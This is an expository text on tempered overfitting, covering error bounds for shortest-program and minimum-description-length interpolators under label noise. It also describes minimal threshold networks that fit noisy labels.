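Manoj and Srebro's Lemma 4.1 limits the error of any interpolating rule by the length of the programs it returns. If E is the expected true error, then

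−log(1 − E) ≤ (average length) / m.

The error E is at most 1 − 2^(−length/m). An interpolator whose length is half a bit per example has an error of at most 0.29, and one with a full bit per example may predict no better than a coin toss.

The counting argument for clean labels gives nearly the same formula if we keep the exact probability (1 − ε)^m that a predictor with true error ε fits the sample, instead of rounding it up to e^(−εm). The threshold for a predictor of length |h| then satisfies −log(1 − ε) = (|h| + log(1/δ))/m. Rounding hardly matters for clean labels, because |h|/m is tiny. But at 40% noise, an interpolator needs 0.971 bits per example, and the exact formula gives an error threshold of 0.49, compared with 0.67 from the approximate one. Other bounds of this kind limit the square of the error. Nikolaou calculates the smallest value that one of them, by Xu and Raginsky, can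 take for an interpolator. When each prediction is either right or wrong, that value reaches 0.5 at about 20% noise.

The proof of Lemma 4.1 uses mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. A program can't carry more bits of information about the training sample than its own length in bits. Because the training examples are independent, the amounts of information it carries about each one add up to no more than the information it carries about the whole sample. On average, it therefore carries at most length/m bits about each of the m examples. The proof assumes that the learner ignores the order of the examples. If it doesn't, we can shuffle them first without changing the average error. An earlier version of the paper, *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (2023), left out the shuffling.

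An interpolator that is often wrong on new examples must contain a lot of information about which examples were in the training sample, and this information takes up space. Suppose we see the program but not the data. Because it interpolates, we know it labels every training example correctly. If it is wrong on a share E of all new examples, this rules out that share of the possibilities for each training example and leaves 1 − E, which amounts to −log(1 − E) bits of information. A program that is wrong half the time therefore contains one bit of information about each training example.

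No bound based on length alone can be better. Manoj and Srebro show this with a source in which every label is 0 and a learner that searches through a list of random functions, each equal to 1 on a share α of inputs, until it finds one that is 0 on all m training inputs. Each function succeeds with probability (1 − α)^m, so the position of the first success in the list takes about −m log(1 − α) bits to write down. The learner's true error is α, the most that Lemma 4.1 allows. The shortest-program rule would do much better on this source, since a very short program can return 0 for every input.

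Combining Lemma 4.1 with the length of the constructed program gives the guarantee for the agnostic setting. The expected true error of the shortest-program rule is at most

1 − 2^(−H(L(h))) + O( (|h| + log m + log b)/m )

for every program h and every sample size. Nothing in the proof depends on where or why h errs. As long as L(h) is below 0.5, its entropy is below 1, so the first part of the bound is also below 0.5. If a short program beats a coin toss, then with enough data the shortest interpolator does so too.

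For the 1,000-bit filter with 10% error and the same allowance of 2,100 bits, the bound is 0.83 with 1,000 emails, which is useless. It falls to 0.38 with 10,000 emails and 0.29 with 100,000, and approaches 0.278 as the number of emails grows.

The guarantee holds for all programs h at once, so the best one to compare with can change as data accumulate. Suppose there is also an elaborate filter of 50,000 bits that errs on only 5% of emails. With 100,000 emails, the elaborate filter gives a bound of 0.42, which is worse than the simple filter's. From about 268,000 emails, the elaborate filter gives the better bound, which is 0.18 with ten million emails. Structural risk minimisation (SRM) adapts in the same way. Manoj and Srebro consider such comparisons at finite sample sizes more relevant to learning than whether a method is optimal in the limit.

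### Random noise uses up the bits

Under random label noise, the constructed program should have an error of 0.18 at 10% noise, but Lemma 4.1 guarantees only 0.278. Lemma 4.2 closes this gap. Let q be the average probability that the program disagrees with h* on a new input. For any interpolating rule,

KL(L*‖q) ≤ (average length − mH(L*)) / m.

The right-hand side is the number of bits per example that the program has beyond those it needs for the noise. The left-hand side is zero only if q equals L*.

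The proof divides the program's information about a training example into information about the input and information about the label given the input. Given the input and h*, the label still has H(L*) bits of uncertainty because of random flipping. Running the program on the input removes all of this uncertainty, because the program fits every training label. So the program carries exactly H(L*) bits about each label given its input, and only its remaining length can hold information about which inputs were in the sample.

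How much information the program carries about its training inputs depends on q, the share of new inputs on which it disagrees with h*. On the training inputs, it disagrees with h* exactly where the label flipped, which is a share L* on average. If q differs from L*, the disagreements carry information about which inputs were in the training sample. For example, if L* is 0.1 and q is 0.3, inputs on which the program disagrees with h* are only a third as common in the training sample as among new inputs. The program therefore carries at least KL(0.1‖0.3), or 0.168 bits, of information about each training input. Adding 0.469 bits for the noise gives 0.637 bits per example. The constructed program needs only slightly more than 0.469, so a program with q = 0.3 is too long to be the shortest.

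The lemma also limits how well the shortest interpolator can predict. As q approaches zero, KL(L*‖q) grows without bound, so the closer an interpolator comes to predicting as well as h*, the more bits per example it needs.

The shortest program has at most |h*| + O(log m + log b) bits to spare. Divided by m, this goes to zero, so q tends to L*. The true error, which equals L* + (1 − 2L*)q, then tends to 2L*(1 − L*). At any given sample size, it differs from this limit by at most

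O( R + √(L* · R) ), where R = (|h*| + log m + log b)/m.

The square root makes convergence fairly slow. With 2,100 spare bits and 100,000 emails at 10% noise, Lemma 4.2 bounds q between 0.057 and 0.159, so the true error is between 0.145 and 0.227. With ten million emails, the true error is between 0.176 and 0.184.

Like Lemma 4.1, this lemma applies to every interpolating rule. If a search finds only a nearly shortest program, its error therefore has the same limit, provided that the number of excess bits grows more slowly than m. If the program stays 10% longer than the minimum, the lemma allows errors from about 0.13 to 0.25 at 10% noise, because the extra bits could make the program better or worse.

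The remaining errors are not systematic. Manoj and Srebro point out that if we trained the rule on many independent samples and took a majority vote, the vote would agree with h* in the limit. Suppose we train just three programs, and each disagrees with h* on a given input with probability 0.1, independently of the others. At least two of them disagree with h* with probability 0.028, so the vote's true error is about 0.122 instead of 0.18. But the vote no longer interpolates, because it usually overrules the one program trained on a particular wrong label.

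### The two limiting errors

The table compares the exact limit under random label noise (third column) with the upper bound for the agnostic setting (last column).

| Noise level L* | Noise bits per example, H(L*) | Random label noise: 2L*(1 − L*) | Agnostic bound: 1 − 2^(−H(L*)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.286 | 0.095 | 0.180 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.180 | 0.278 |
| 0.2 | 0.722 | 0.320 | 0.394 |
| 0.3 | 0.881 | 0.420 | 0.457 |
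| 0.4 | 0.971 | 0.480 | 0.490 |

The values in both columns are between L* and 0.5, so overfitting is tempered in both cases. Under random label noise it is never benign, whereas SRM's error would eventually reach L*.

Under random label noise, the shortest interpolator at most doubles the best possible error. The agnostic bound is looser when noise is low. It is about 5.4 times L* at 1% noise. At 0.1% it is 7.9 times L*, which allows the shortest interpolator to get nearly eight labels in a thousand wrong when a short program gets only one wrong. Zhu and Srebro show that the ratio grows without limit as L* goes to zero.

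### Running time

Nobody could run the constructed program. In the image example, the table has 2^5,498 cells, so the program would have to search through 2^(2^5,498) possible tables before classifying a single image. Its running time is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

The shortest-program rule is a theoretical device, but the slowness of the search still matters because practical learners choose among programs that run quickly, and the theorem doesn't cover them. Without the slow search, the shortest fast interpolator might be much longer than |h| + mH(L(h)) bits, and both lemmas would then give weaker guarantees. Manoj and Srebro discuss a rule that returns the interpolating program with the smallest worst-case running time, and another that returns the neural network with the fewest connections. They note that their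 results would extend to both rules given an explicit, fast substitute for the table with seeds of about the same length. In *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) later built an efficient substitute for the table that works for networks of simple on-off units.

The results still hold for more powerful description languages, even those that allow logical statements about infinitely many objects, which no computer could check. The proof only requires a language that can express "the lexicographically first table that works".

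### Inputs that are hard to tell apart

So far, b has been the number of bits in an input. When inputs are infinite strings, b is instead the number of leading bits needed to tell all the inputs in the sample apart. The limits hold as long as log b grows more slowly than m.

This condition is mild. If the bits are independent coin tosses, 10,000 inputs typically differ from one another within about the first 27 bits. Even if the inputs were identical for the first billion bits, each log b term would be only about 30 bits. The condition also holds if differences become rarer along the string, with the i-th bit adding only about 1/i bits of entropy to the ones before it.

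The bound on program length must depend on b to some extent. There are fewer than b programs shorter than log b bits. If we run all of them on an input and write down their answers, we get a string of fewer than b bits. There are 2^b possible inputs but fewer than 2^b such strings, so two inputs must produce the same string. If we label one of them 0 and the other 1, no program shorter than log b bits fits even this sample of two. Manoj and Srebro credit Alexander Razborov with the argument, which also led them to the idea of describing a table by searching for it. They don't know whether the dependence on b ever makes the predictions worse. An input may require a long program without making that program inaccurate.

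### Whether the agnostic bound is exact

The limit is known exactly under random label noise, but only an upper bound is known in the agnostic setting. The true worst case there could be lower, perhaps as low as 2L*(1 − L*).

Some data sources give errors well below that curve. In an example from Manoj and Srebro, a share α of the inputs have labels that are 1 with probability β, where β is at most one half, and all other labels follow a simple rule without error. The best possible error, L*, is αβ, and the shortest-program rule has a limiting error of 2αβ(1 − β). When L* = 0.1, the limit is 0.18 if every input has a 10% chance of being labeled 1, 0.15 if 40% of inputs have a 25% chance, and 0.10 if 20% of inputs have a 50% chance. In the last case, interpolation adds no error, because no predictor can do better than guessing on those inputs.

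In these examples, a program can compute the probability that a given input has label 1. Manoj and Srebro expect, but don't prove in general, that whenever this is possible, the rule will in the limit predict 1 with that same probability. Its error would then never exceed 2L*(1 − L*). The error might be higher when a short program gives the best prediction for each input, but only a very long program, or none at all, can compute how reliable that prediction is. For instance, an annotator might mislabel emails according to an extremely complicated rule.

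The proof for random label noise fails here because the labels may not be random. If the annotator's rule fixes the label of every email, knowing the email leaves no uncertainty about its label. The length bound still allows the shortest program H(L*) bits per example, but we can no longer show that recording noise takes all of them. Those bits could instead hold information about which emails were in the sample, as with the perverse learner, and the program could then be wrong more often on other emails. It is an open question whether the shortest interpolator is ever such a program. The length bound and Lemma 4.1 are each as tight as possible, so an improvement would have to use some property of the shortest program other than its length.

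Zhu and Srebro later prove that, for a related rule, two-part-code MDL, the worst limiting error over all choices of data and description language is exactly 1 − 2^(−H(L*)). But unlike the shortest-program rule, two-part-code MDL may leave labels unfitted, and the language in their proof does not resemble a programming language. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, extend the result to rules that draw each prediction from a weighted mixture of predictors. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an example of a source for which the shortest-program rule has a limiting error above 2L*(1 − L*), or a proof that there is none.

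## The shortest description in an unfavourable language

The guarantee for shortest programs holds because a program can correct a good predictor's training errors compactly. Other description languages may have no compact way to write corrections. In such a language, the shortest interpolator can do worse than a coin toss, even with unlimited data and a very short predictor that is right 90% of the time. Zhu and Srebro prove this with an example in which every predictor reads a single bit of the input.

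### A predictor that fits by luck

Suppose that half of all emails are spam and that each email comes with an infinite row of yes-or-no flags, numbered from 0. Flag 0 differs from the label with probability L*, and every other flag differs from it with a larger probability L′. Given the label, the flags are independent of each other. The language can only describe predictors that copy one flag. The predictor h₀, which copies flag 0, therefore has a true error of L*, and all the others have a true error of L′.

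The description of hᵢ takes log(i·(log i)² + 10) bits, which is 3.3 bits for h₀. For predictors far down the list, this is log i bits plus a much smaller term. The smaller term is needed because lengths of exactly log i would violate Kraft's inequality.

Let L* be 0.1 and L′ be 0.4, and let the learner see 50 emails. The good predictor h₀ fits all 50 labels with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Any particular bad predictor fits them with probability 0.6^50, or about 8 in a trillion. But the list of bad predictors is infinite, so some fit by luck, and the first to fit typically has an index near 10^11. Writing that index takes about 37 bits, and the smaller term adds about 10. The shortest interpolator is therefore a bad predictor in more than 99% of samples, and it then gets 40% of new emails wrong.

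A larger sample doesn't help. With 500 emails, h₀ fits every label with a probability of about 10^(−23), while the first lucky predictor has an index near 10^111 and takes about 368 bits to describe. It still gets 40% of new emails wrong, because its luck with the training emails has no effect on new ones. Its length is about 0.74 bits per email, and its 40% error is exactly the largest that Lemma 4.1 of Manoj and Srebro allows for an interpolator of that length.

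The bad predictors can be much worse than this. If L′ is 0.9, the first one that fits all 50 training emails has an index near 10^50 and gets nine in ten new emails wrong. Zhu and Srebro show that for any noise level above zero, the limiting error of the shortest interpolator can be arbitrarily close to 1. Errors above one half are possible here because the language has no way to reverse a flag. A reversed flag would be wrong only 10% of the time, and one of the first few hundred would probably fit all 50 labels. Errors just below one half would still be possible if the language could reverse flags.

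### What the language lacks

In a programming language, h₀ with a seed that corrects its training errors would take about 0.469 bits per email, while the lucky flag with L′ = 0.4 takes 0.737. On a large sample, the lucky flag would therefore not be the shortest interpolator in that language, but the language of flags has no description of the corrected h₀.

Adding ordinary exception lists to the language would not be enough. At 30 bits per listed email, a list uses about 3 bits per training email. That figure grows with the sample because it takes more bits to tell the emails apart, while the lucky flag uses the same number of bits per email at any sample size.

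The language also can't combine flags. When L′ is 0.4, a majority vote over 101 of the bad flags is right about 98% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as more flags are included. The whole row of flags therefore determines the label, although no single flag does. A short program can take such a vote, so the error of the shortest-program rule would tend to zero on the same source.

### Putting a price on training errors

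Two-part-code MDL, unlike the shortest interpolator, can leave labels unfitted. MDL stands for minimum description length, a principle that Jorma Rissanen developed from the late 1970s onward. It treats learning as compression. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the training emails, while only the sender has the labels. The sender first transmits a predictor h and then a list of the labels that h gets wrong. If h gets k of the m labels wrong, the message takes

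|h| + log C(m, k)

bits, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The second term is close to mH(k/m). The rule picks the predictor that makes the whole message shortest, and then predicts with h alone, without the list. With our 50 emails, h₀ typically makes five errors and needs 3.3 + 21.0 = 24.3 bits. The lucky flag makes none but needs about 47, so two-part-code MDL picks h₀.

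Zhu and Srebro study a family of such rules, which minimise

λ|h| + log C(m, k)

among predictors with a training error of at most one half. The number λ is the price of a bit of description compared with a bit of the error list. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary two-part-code MDL. As λ falls toward 0 on a given sample, fitting the labels comes to matter more than any difference in length, and the rule returns the shortest interpolator. Zhu and Srebro call this the case λ = 0.

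In the earlier example of a 1,000-bit filter with 10% error and a 50,000-bit filter with 5% error, the rule with λ = 1 switches to the longer filter at about 268,000 emails, the same point as in the bound for shortest programs. It switches at about 2.7 million emails with λ = 10 and at about 27,000 with λ = 0.1. A low λ therefore lets the rule choose a long predictor on little evidence, so it can more easily choose one that fits the data by luck.

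### The worst error for each λ

How low must λ be for a lucky flag to win? Suppose we look for a flag with true error L′ that gets only a share p of the training labels wrong. We must search through about 2^(m·KL(p‖L′)) flags to find one, so its description takes about m·KL(p‖L′) bits. Its error list takes another mH(p). The good predictor has a short description and pays about mH(L*) for its error list. For large samples, a bad flag therefore wins if some p makes

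λ·KL(p‖L′) + H(p)

smaller than H(L*).

For λ up to 1, the expression is smallest at p = 0, where the flag fits every label. It then equals −λ log(1 − L′), and the bad flag is selected whenever L′ is below 1 − 2^(−H(L*)/λ). For λ above 1, description length has more weight, and the expression is smallest for a bad flag that gets some labels wrong. At λ = 2 and L* = 0.1, for example, a flag with a true error of almost 17% can be selected if it gets only 4% of the training labels wrong.

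No language or source can do more damage than this. With high probability, every predictor h satisfies

KL(training error of h ‖ true error of h) ≤ (|h| + a term of order log m)/m,

so a predictor's training error can be far below its true error only if its description is long. We multiply both sides by λ and add the entropy of the training error. On the right we now have the quantity that the rule minimises, divided by m, apart from small terms. It can't be larger for the predictor that the rule picks than for h*, where it tends to H(L*). On the left is the same expression as in the counterexample, with p as the training error. The two calculations therefore give the same worst limiting error.

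The table gives this error for three noise levels.

| λ | L* = 0.01 | L* = 0.1 | L* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.429 | 0.961 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.106 | 0.478 | 0.705 |
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.278 | 0.457 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.166 | 0.354 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.110 | 0.309 |

When λ is at least 1, the worst error is below one half at every noise level below one half, so overfitting is tempered. For smaller λ, this holds only if H(L*) is less than λ. At 10% noise, the critical value of λ is 0.469, where the worst error is exactly 0.5. At λ = 0.5, the rule is still slightly better than random guessing, but it would not be if the noise rose to 11%. For any fixed λ, the worst error exceeds L*, and the ratio of the worst error to L* grows without limit as the noise level approaches zero.

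To reach L* in the limit, λ has to grow with the sample. Zhu and Srebro bound the excess error by a constant times

1/λ + λ(|h*| + log m)/m + √((log m)³/m),

where the constant depends only on how close L* is to one half. The first term vanishes if λ grows without limit, and the second vanishes if λ grows more slowly than m/log m. The sum of these two terms is smallest when λ is √(m/(|h*| + log m)). For a filter of 1,000 bits, this is about 10 with 100,000 emails and about 99 with ten million. Structural risk minimisation, which also reaches L*, roughly corresponds to letting λ grow like √m.

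If λ grows as fast as a large enough multiple of m, the rule becomes useless again because it underfits. Zhu and Srebro show this with a language of two predictors. The good one has prior weight 0.1 and the bad one 0.9, so the good one's description is 3.17 bits longer. An error list takes at most about m bits, so once λ exceeds 10m, the rule always picks the bad predictor, even if its error is almost 0.5. They don't know what happens when λ grows at a rate between m/log m and m.

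### The earlier result for λ = 1

Two-part-code MDL was used for classification in the 1980s, for example to choose decision trees. Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (2007) that the method's error can stay above L* however large the sample. They had published a shorter version in 2004.

Their example also has one good flag and endlessly many bad ones, but it divides emails into easy and hard. On easy emails, all the bad flags are right. On hard emails, each bad flag is an independent coin toss. For the bad flags to have a true error of L′, a share 2L′ of emails must be hard. A lucky flag needs to match only the hard emails by chance, which takes one bit for each of them, or 2L′ bits per email on average. It beats the good flag if 2L′ is less than H(L*), so the limiting error can come arbitrarily close to H(L*)/2.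 At 10% noise, this is 0.234.

Zhu and Srebro get 0.278 because their bad flags can err on any email. A flag with true error L′ then needs −log(1 − L′) bits of luck per email to match the labels, which is less than 2L′ for every L′ between 0 and one half. When L′ is a quarter, for example, it needs 0.415 bits instead of 0.5. Flags with a somewhat higher true error can therefore still be chosen.

The 2007 paper gave no upper limit on the error of two-part-code MDL, so in the worst case the rule might have been no better than guessing. Grünwald and Langford proved an upper limit of H(L*) for the Bayes predictor, which takes a vote of all predictors weighted by how probable the data make them, but H(L*) exceeds one half once the noise is above 11%. Zhu and Srebro's curve is the first upper limit for two-part-code MDL, and it is below one half whenever L* is.

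Even a correct prior does not prevent the failure. Grünwald and Langford consider a case where the best flag is drawn at random, with exactly the probabilities in the learner's prior. Whichever flag is drawn, two-part-code MDL ends up with a worse one, while a version of structural risk minimisation that uses the same prior reaches L*. The failure must therefore come from how two-part-code MDL treats errors.

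### Why random label noise is a kinder case

At λ = 1, the rule picks the predictor that is most probable on the assumption that some predictor is correct and labels flip at random with the same unknown probability for every input. This assumption is true under random label noise but false in the counterexample, because the other flags contain information about the label that flag 0 does not.

This difference determines whether a lucky flag can have a short description. Under random label noise, no code that describes the labels given the emails can average less than H(L*) bits per label. The two-part message is such a code, so no predictor can make it much shorter than h* does. For example, suppose flag 0 gives the correct label, the annotator flips 10% of labels, and another flag disagrees with flag 0 on a share q of emails. To fit every label, this other flag must agree with flag 0 on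 the 90% of emails whose labels the annotator did not flip and disagree on the rest. The probability of this is highest at q = 0.1, where it is 2^(−0.469m). Describing the lucky flag therefore takes at least 0.469 bits per email, as much as the error list of h₀. In the counterexample, describing a flag with L′ = 0.2 takes only 0.322 bits per email, because the flag is right 80% of the time even where flag 0 is wrong.

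A 1991 theorem by Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover implies that under random label noise, two-part-code MDL reaches L* in the limit for any fixed source and language. How much data this takes depends on the source and the language, and no sample size is large enough for all of them. If we choose the worst source and language separately for each sample size, the error stays above L*. Zhu and Srebro show that the limit of this worst-case error is at most 2L*(1 − L*), or 0.18 at 10% noise, and they leave open whether it can be that high.

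The shortest interpolator is not protected in this way. Suppose the labels are copies of flag 0 with some flipped at random, and all the other flags are coin tosses. Flag 0 will almost never fit a large sample perfectly, but some other flag will. Describing that flag takes about one bit per email, and its true error is 0.5.

Even for two-part-code MDL, the noise must be evenly spread. In a variant of their example, Grünwald and Langford let the good flag err only on hard emails, and no predictor can do better than this flag. With L* = 0.1 and L′ = 0.2, 40% of emails are hard, and the good flag gets a quarter of them wrong. Its error list takes 0.469 bits per email, while a lucky flag takes 0.4, so the lucky flag gives the shorter description. If the code listed errors separately for hard and easy emails, the good flag's list would take 0.4 × H(0.25) = 0.325 bits per email, and the good flag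 would give the shorter description. Bayesian methods for decision trees often do something similar by estimating a separate noise rate for each leaf. But in general, the learner doesn't know which emails are hard.

### λ as an assumption about noise

Zhu and colleagues show what choosing another λ means in Bayesian terms. They study a rule that draws its predictor at random from a weighted mixture and has the same worst-case curve. At λ = 1, it estimates the noise rate from the data and then weights each predictor by its probability given that rate. For any other λ, it does the same but starts with a prior on the noise rate η that is proportional to

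((1 − η)^λ + η^λ)^(−m/λ).

This prior depends on the sample size m. At λ = 2 with 100 examples, a noise rate of one half gets about 10^15 times the weight of a rate near zero. A learner with λ above 1 therefore acts as if the labels were very noisy, and for a given λ this bias gets stronger as the sample grows. It makes the learner less likely to select a long predictor that fits almost perfectly.

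An ordinary Bayesian would choose the prior before knowing how many examples there will be. Zhu and colleagues prove that every such prior that meets mild conditions leads to the same limit as λ = 1. The worst-case errors are at least as high if the learner averages over all noise rates instead of estimating one, but it is not known whether they can be higher.

Grünwald and Langford show that another possible repair, letting the model average several predictors, can make predictions worse. In their example, one of three flags, chosen at random for each email, is right, and the other two copy the same coin toss. Each flag is wrong a third of the time. The average that assigns the most accurate probabilities gives the three flags equal weight. But whenever the coin toss is wrong, the two flags that copy it outvote the third, so the average is wrong half the time.

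### How much depends on the language

The counterexample for λ = 1 needs a language in which the k-th predictor takes only about log k bits to describe, as in Rissanen's standard code for whole numbers. If it takes twice as many bits, so does a lucky flag, and Grünwald and Langford's argument gives errors only up to H(L*)/4, or 0.117 at 10% noise. If it takes three times as many, the argument fails at 10% noise, although it still works at lower noise levels. Longer descriptions make no difference to the shortest interpolator, because it is chosen only from predictors that fit every label, and h₀ is almost never one of them.

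A finite language confines the damage to small samples. With a million flags and L′ = 0.4, we can expect a lucky flag for up to about 27 emails. Beyond that, probably no flag fits all the labels. But the number of predictors grows quickly with the length of their descriptions, so a language that allows long descriptions can contain predictors that fit much larger samples by luck.

In response to criticism that their example was unnatural, Grünwald and Langford agree that nobody is likely to meet it in practice, but they think related problems could occur in realistic settings. An experiment from the 1990s shows that the choice of code can matter in practice. Michael Kearns and colleagues found that two-part-code MDL predicted poorly when used to locate the points where a noisy sequence of bits changes. Murli Viswanathan and colleagues later attributed this to the code, which did not take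 into account how precisely each change point needed to be stated. With a slightly different code, the method apparently did well.

In the blog post *It's MDL Jim, but not as we know it* (2007), Grünwald accepts that practical MDL methods have a subjective component, contrary to what some people have claimed. He also writes that MDL finds the truth in the limit if the model contains it, but may fail if the model contains only a good approximation. The good flag in the counterexample is such an approximation.

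Zhu and Srebro regard their curve as a baseline because they assume nothing about the language, and particular languages can do better. In a programming language, the shortest interpolator has the same guarantee that a learner with an arbitrary language gets only by raising λ from 0 to 1, which means accepting some training errors.

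## The smallest threshold network that fits noisy labels

The proof for shortest programs corrects the errors of h* with a hash function that takes an impossibly long search to compute. A neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot run such a search. Harel and colleagues replaced the search with a hash function that a shallow network can compute. They proved that, for a simple kind of network, the smallest one that fits noisy labels has the same limiting error as the shortest program under random label noise, and the same upper bound on error under arbitrary noise.

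### Networks with weights of 0 or 1

The network takes an input of d bits and consists of layers of threshold units. Each unit receives the outputs of all units in the previous layer, multiplies each output by a weight of 0 or 1, and adds up the results. It then multiplies the sum by 1, 0 or −1, adds a whole number called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a unit with multiplier 1 and bias −2 outputs 1 when at least three of the inputs with weight 1 are on. A unit with multiplier −1 and bias 3 outputs 1 when at most two of them are on.

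The depth of a network is the number of layers after the input, and its size is the number of weights, including those that are 0. A network with 100 input bits, one layer of 50 units and a single output unit has 100 × 50 + 50 = 5,050 weights. The learner fixes the depth in advance but may choose the width of every layer. It returns a network that fits all the training labels with as few weights as possible.

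The number of weights in one of these networks is nearly its description length in bits. Each weight takes one bit. Biases and multipliers take more, but there are far fewer of them. The order of the units within a layer doesn't matter, so we can sort them and describe repeated values compactly. A network with w weights and a known depth takes w bits plus a term of order √w · log w. The two lemmas that bound an interpolator's error by its length therefore apply here, with the number of weights in place of the length.

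The correct labels come from a "teacher" h*, a fixed network of the same kind. A fraction L* of the labels then flip, at random or in an arbitrary pattern. As with programs, the proof requires a small interpolator. The obvious candidate combines the teacher with a second network that outputs 1 on exactly the training inputs whose labels flipped.

### A seed of the right length

A pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long string that passes a given set of tests about as often as a truly random string would, and many such generators are fast. Here the string has one bit for every possible input, and the test is whether it has a 1 on the flipped training inputs and a 0 on the other training inputs. A random string with the right share of 1s passes with probability 2^(−mH(L*)). If the generator matches this probability with an error smaller than the probability itself, at least one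 seed must produce a string that passes, and we can build that seed into the network.

The problem is that a pseudorandom generator may need a seed of about 2 log(1/ε) bits to match probabilities to within an error ε, and some sets of tests provably require a seed this long. The seed would then take about 2mH(L*) bits. For 10,000 images with 10% of labels flipped, that is about 9,380 bits instead of 4,690.

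If the length doubled, both lemmas would allow errors of up to about 0.48 at 10% noise, and above 11% noise they would no longer show that the network predicts better than random guessing. The leading term in the number of weights must therefore be exactly mH(L*), and the remaining terms must grow more slowly than m.

Harel and colleagues avoid the doubling by requiring only a hitting set generator. For every test that random strings pass with probability greater than some tiny ε, such a generator must have at least one seed whose output passes. Choosing a generator at random shows that seeds of about log(1/ε) bits are enough, and the table that Manoj and Srebro's program searches for is a generator of this kind. Harel and colleagues still needed one that a small, shallow network could compute.

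### Storing the flips in fourteen layers

The network first replaces each input with a short code. Each code bit is the parity of some set of input bits, meaning it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If we choose the sets at random, two different inputs agree on any one code bit with probability one half. With 2 log m code bits, they agree on all of them with probability at most 1/m². A sample of m inputs contains fewer than m²/2 pairs, so some choice of sets gives every training input its own code. For the 10,000 images, this shortens each input from 784 bits to 28.

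The network now needs a table with one entry per code, but only the entries for the training inputs matter. Harel and colleagues put the codes in order and cut the table into about (mH(L*))^(3/4) blocks, chosen so that no block is much harder to match by chance than any other. The probability of getting all the required entries in one block right by chance is then 2^(-b), where b is about (mH(L*))^(1/4).

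A standard generator can fill a single block. Its seed lists the k coefficients of a polynomial over a finite field, and the network evaluates that polynomial at the input's code. Any k of the resulting values behave like independent random draws, which is enough for a block that needs only a few bits to come out right by chance. Earlier research had shown that shallow threshold networks can do this arithmetic, but the seeds are too long by a factor that grows like the square of log m.

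To shorten the seeds, the network uses a second hash function that expands a short string into a full seed. All blocks share this function, so the network stores it only once. Harel and colleagues show that, for some choice of the function, every block has a short string whose seed produces the right entries. Each string takes about (mH(L*))^(1/4) bits plus a small multiple of log m. Multiplying by the number of blocks gives a total of mH(L*) bits plus lower-order terms.

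Given an input, the network uses six layers to compute the code, find the block it belongs to and look up the string for that block. Another eight layers stretch the string into a seed and compute the table entry.

Most of the weights are in the lookup, at least for very large samples. One layer has a unit for each block, and only the unit for the current block outputs 1. The next layer has a unit for each bit of the string. The weight from a block's unit to a bit's unit is the bit, 0 or 1, so storing one bit takes exactly one weight, which is why the leading constant is 1.

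The exponent 3/4 comes from a compromise over the number of blocks. Fewer blocks would mean longer strings, and the amount of arithmetic grows roughly with the cube of their length. With more blocks, the extra log m bits per string would add up. A hash function that needs less arithmetic would lower the exponent to just above 2/3, but the network would need many more layers.

In total, a network of depth 14 can store any k flips among m examples with

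log C(m, k) + (log C(m, k))^(3/4) · polylog(m) + O(d² log m)

weights, where C(m, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items from m, and polylog(m) stands for some fixed power of log m. The first term is close to mH(k/m).

### Combining the flips with the teacher

The interpolating network runs the teacher and the flip-storing network side by side and takes the XOR of their outputs, which reverses the teacher's output wherever a label flipped. The XOR adds two layers. In the first, one unit tests whether at least one of the two outputs is 1, and another tests whether at most one is. The final unit outputs 1 if both conditions hold. With a teacher of at most 14 layers, the combined network has depth 16.

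When the two networks run side by side, the combined network also includes weights between the teacher and the flip-storing network, because every unit has a weight for every unit in the layer before. These extra weights are all 0, but they count towards the size. There are at most about 2n* times the width of the flip-storing network, where n* is the number of units in the teacher. This width grows only like m^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors, so the extra weights eventually become negligible next to the mH(L*) useful ones. If the width grew in proportion to m, the extra weights would outnumber the useful ones for all but the smallest teachers. For the extra weights to be negligible, m must be much larger than the fourth power of n*, which is 100 million for a teacher with 100 units, although the exact condition is milder when noise is low.

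The smallest interpolating network has at most as many weights as this construction, so its description takes mH(L*) bits plus terms that grow more slowly than m. The lemmas then give its expected true error. Under random label noise, the error tends to 2L*(1 − L*), which is 0.18 at 10% noise. Under arbitrary noise, its limit is at most 1 − 2^(−H(L*)), which is 0.278 at the same noise level. Overfitting is therefore tempered in both cases. These results hold for any fixed depth that is at least 16 and at least two more than the teacher's.

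Evaluating one of these networks takes roughly one addition per weight, so they are fast, unlike the program that searches for its table. The guarantee for shortest programs therefore doesn't depend on allowing extremely slow predictors. It carries over to a restricted language as long as corrections can be written in that language about as compactly as information theory permits. The shortest interpolator failed in the language of flags, where corrections could not be written at all.

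The proven rate of convergence is much slower than for shortest programs. If we ignore logarithmic factors, the bound on the distance from 2L*(1 − L*) shrinks like m^(−1/8), so reducing it tenfold takes 100 million times as much data, compared with 100 times as much for shortest programs.

### How much data the theorem needs

Manoj and Srebro assumed that an input never appears with two different labels. Random flips can give repeated d-bit inputs different labels, so Harel and colleagues instead require such conflicts to be very unlikely. The probability of a conflict is at most m²/2 times the probability of the most common input. If the d bits are independent coin tosses, every input has probability 2^(−d), so m must be well below 2^(d/2). It must also be well above d² log d, so that the mH(L*) weights that store flips outnumber those that compute the codes.

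For d = 100, these conditions require m to be well above 66,000 and well below 10^15. Even with a trillion examples, the probability of a conflict is below one in a million. For d = 20, no sample size meets the conditions, because d² log d is about 1,700, which is more than 2^(d/2) = 1,024. In the theorem's limit, therefore, inputs get longer as the sample grows.

Real inputs are rarely uniform, and the upper limit can be much lower when they aren't. With a million emails, the theorem requires that even the most common email make up well under a trillionth of the traffic, a condition that a popular newsletter would violate.

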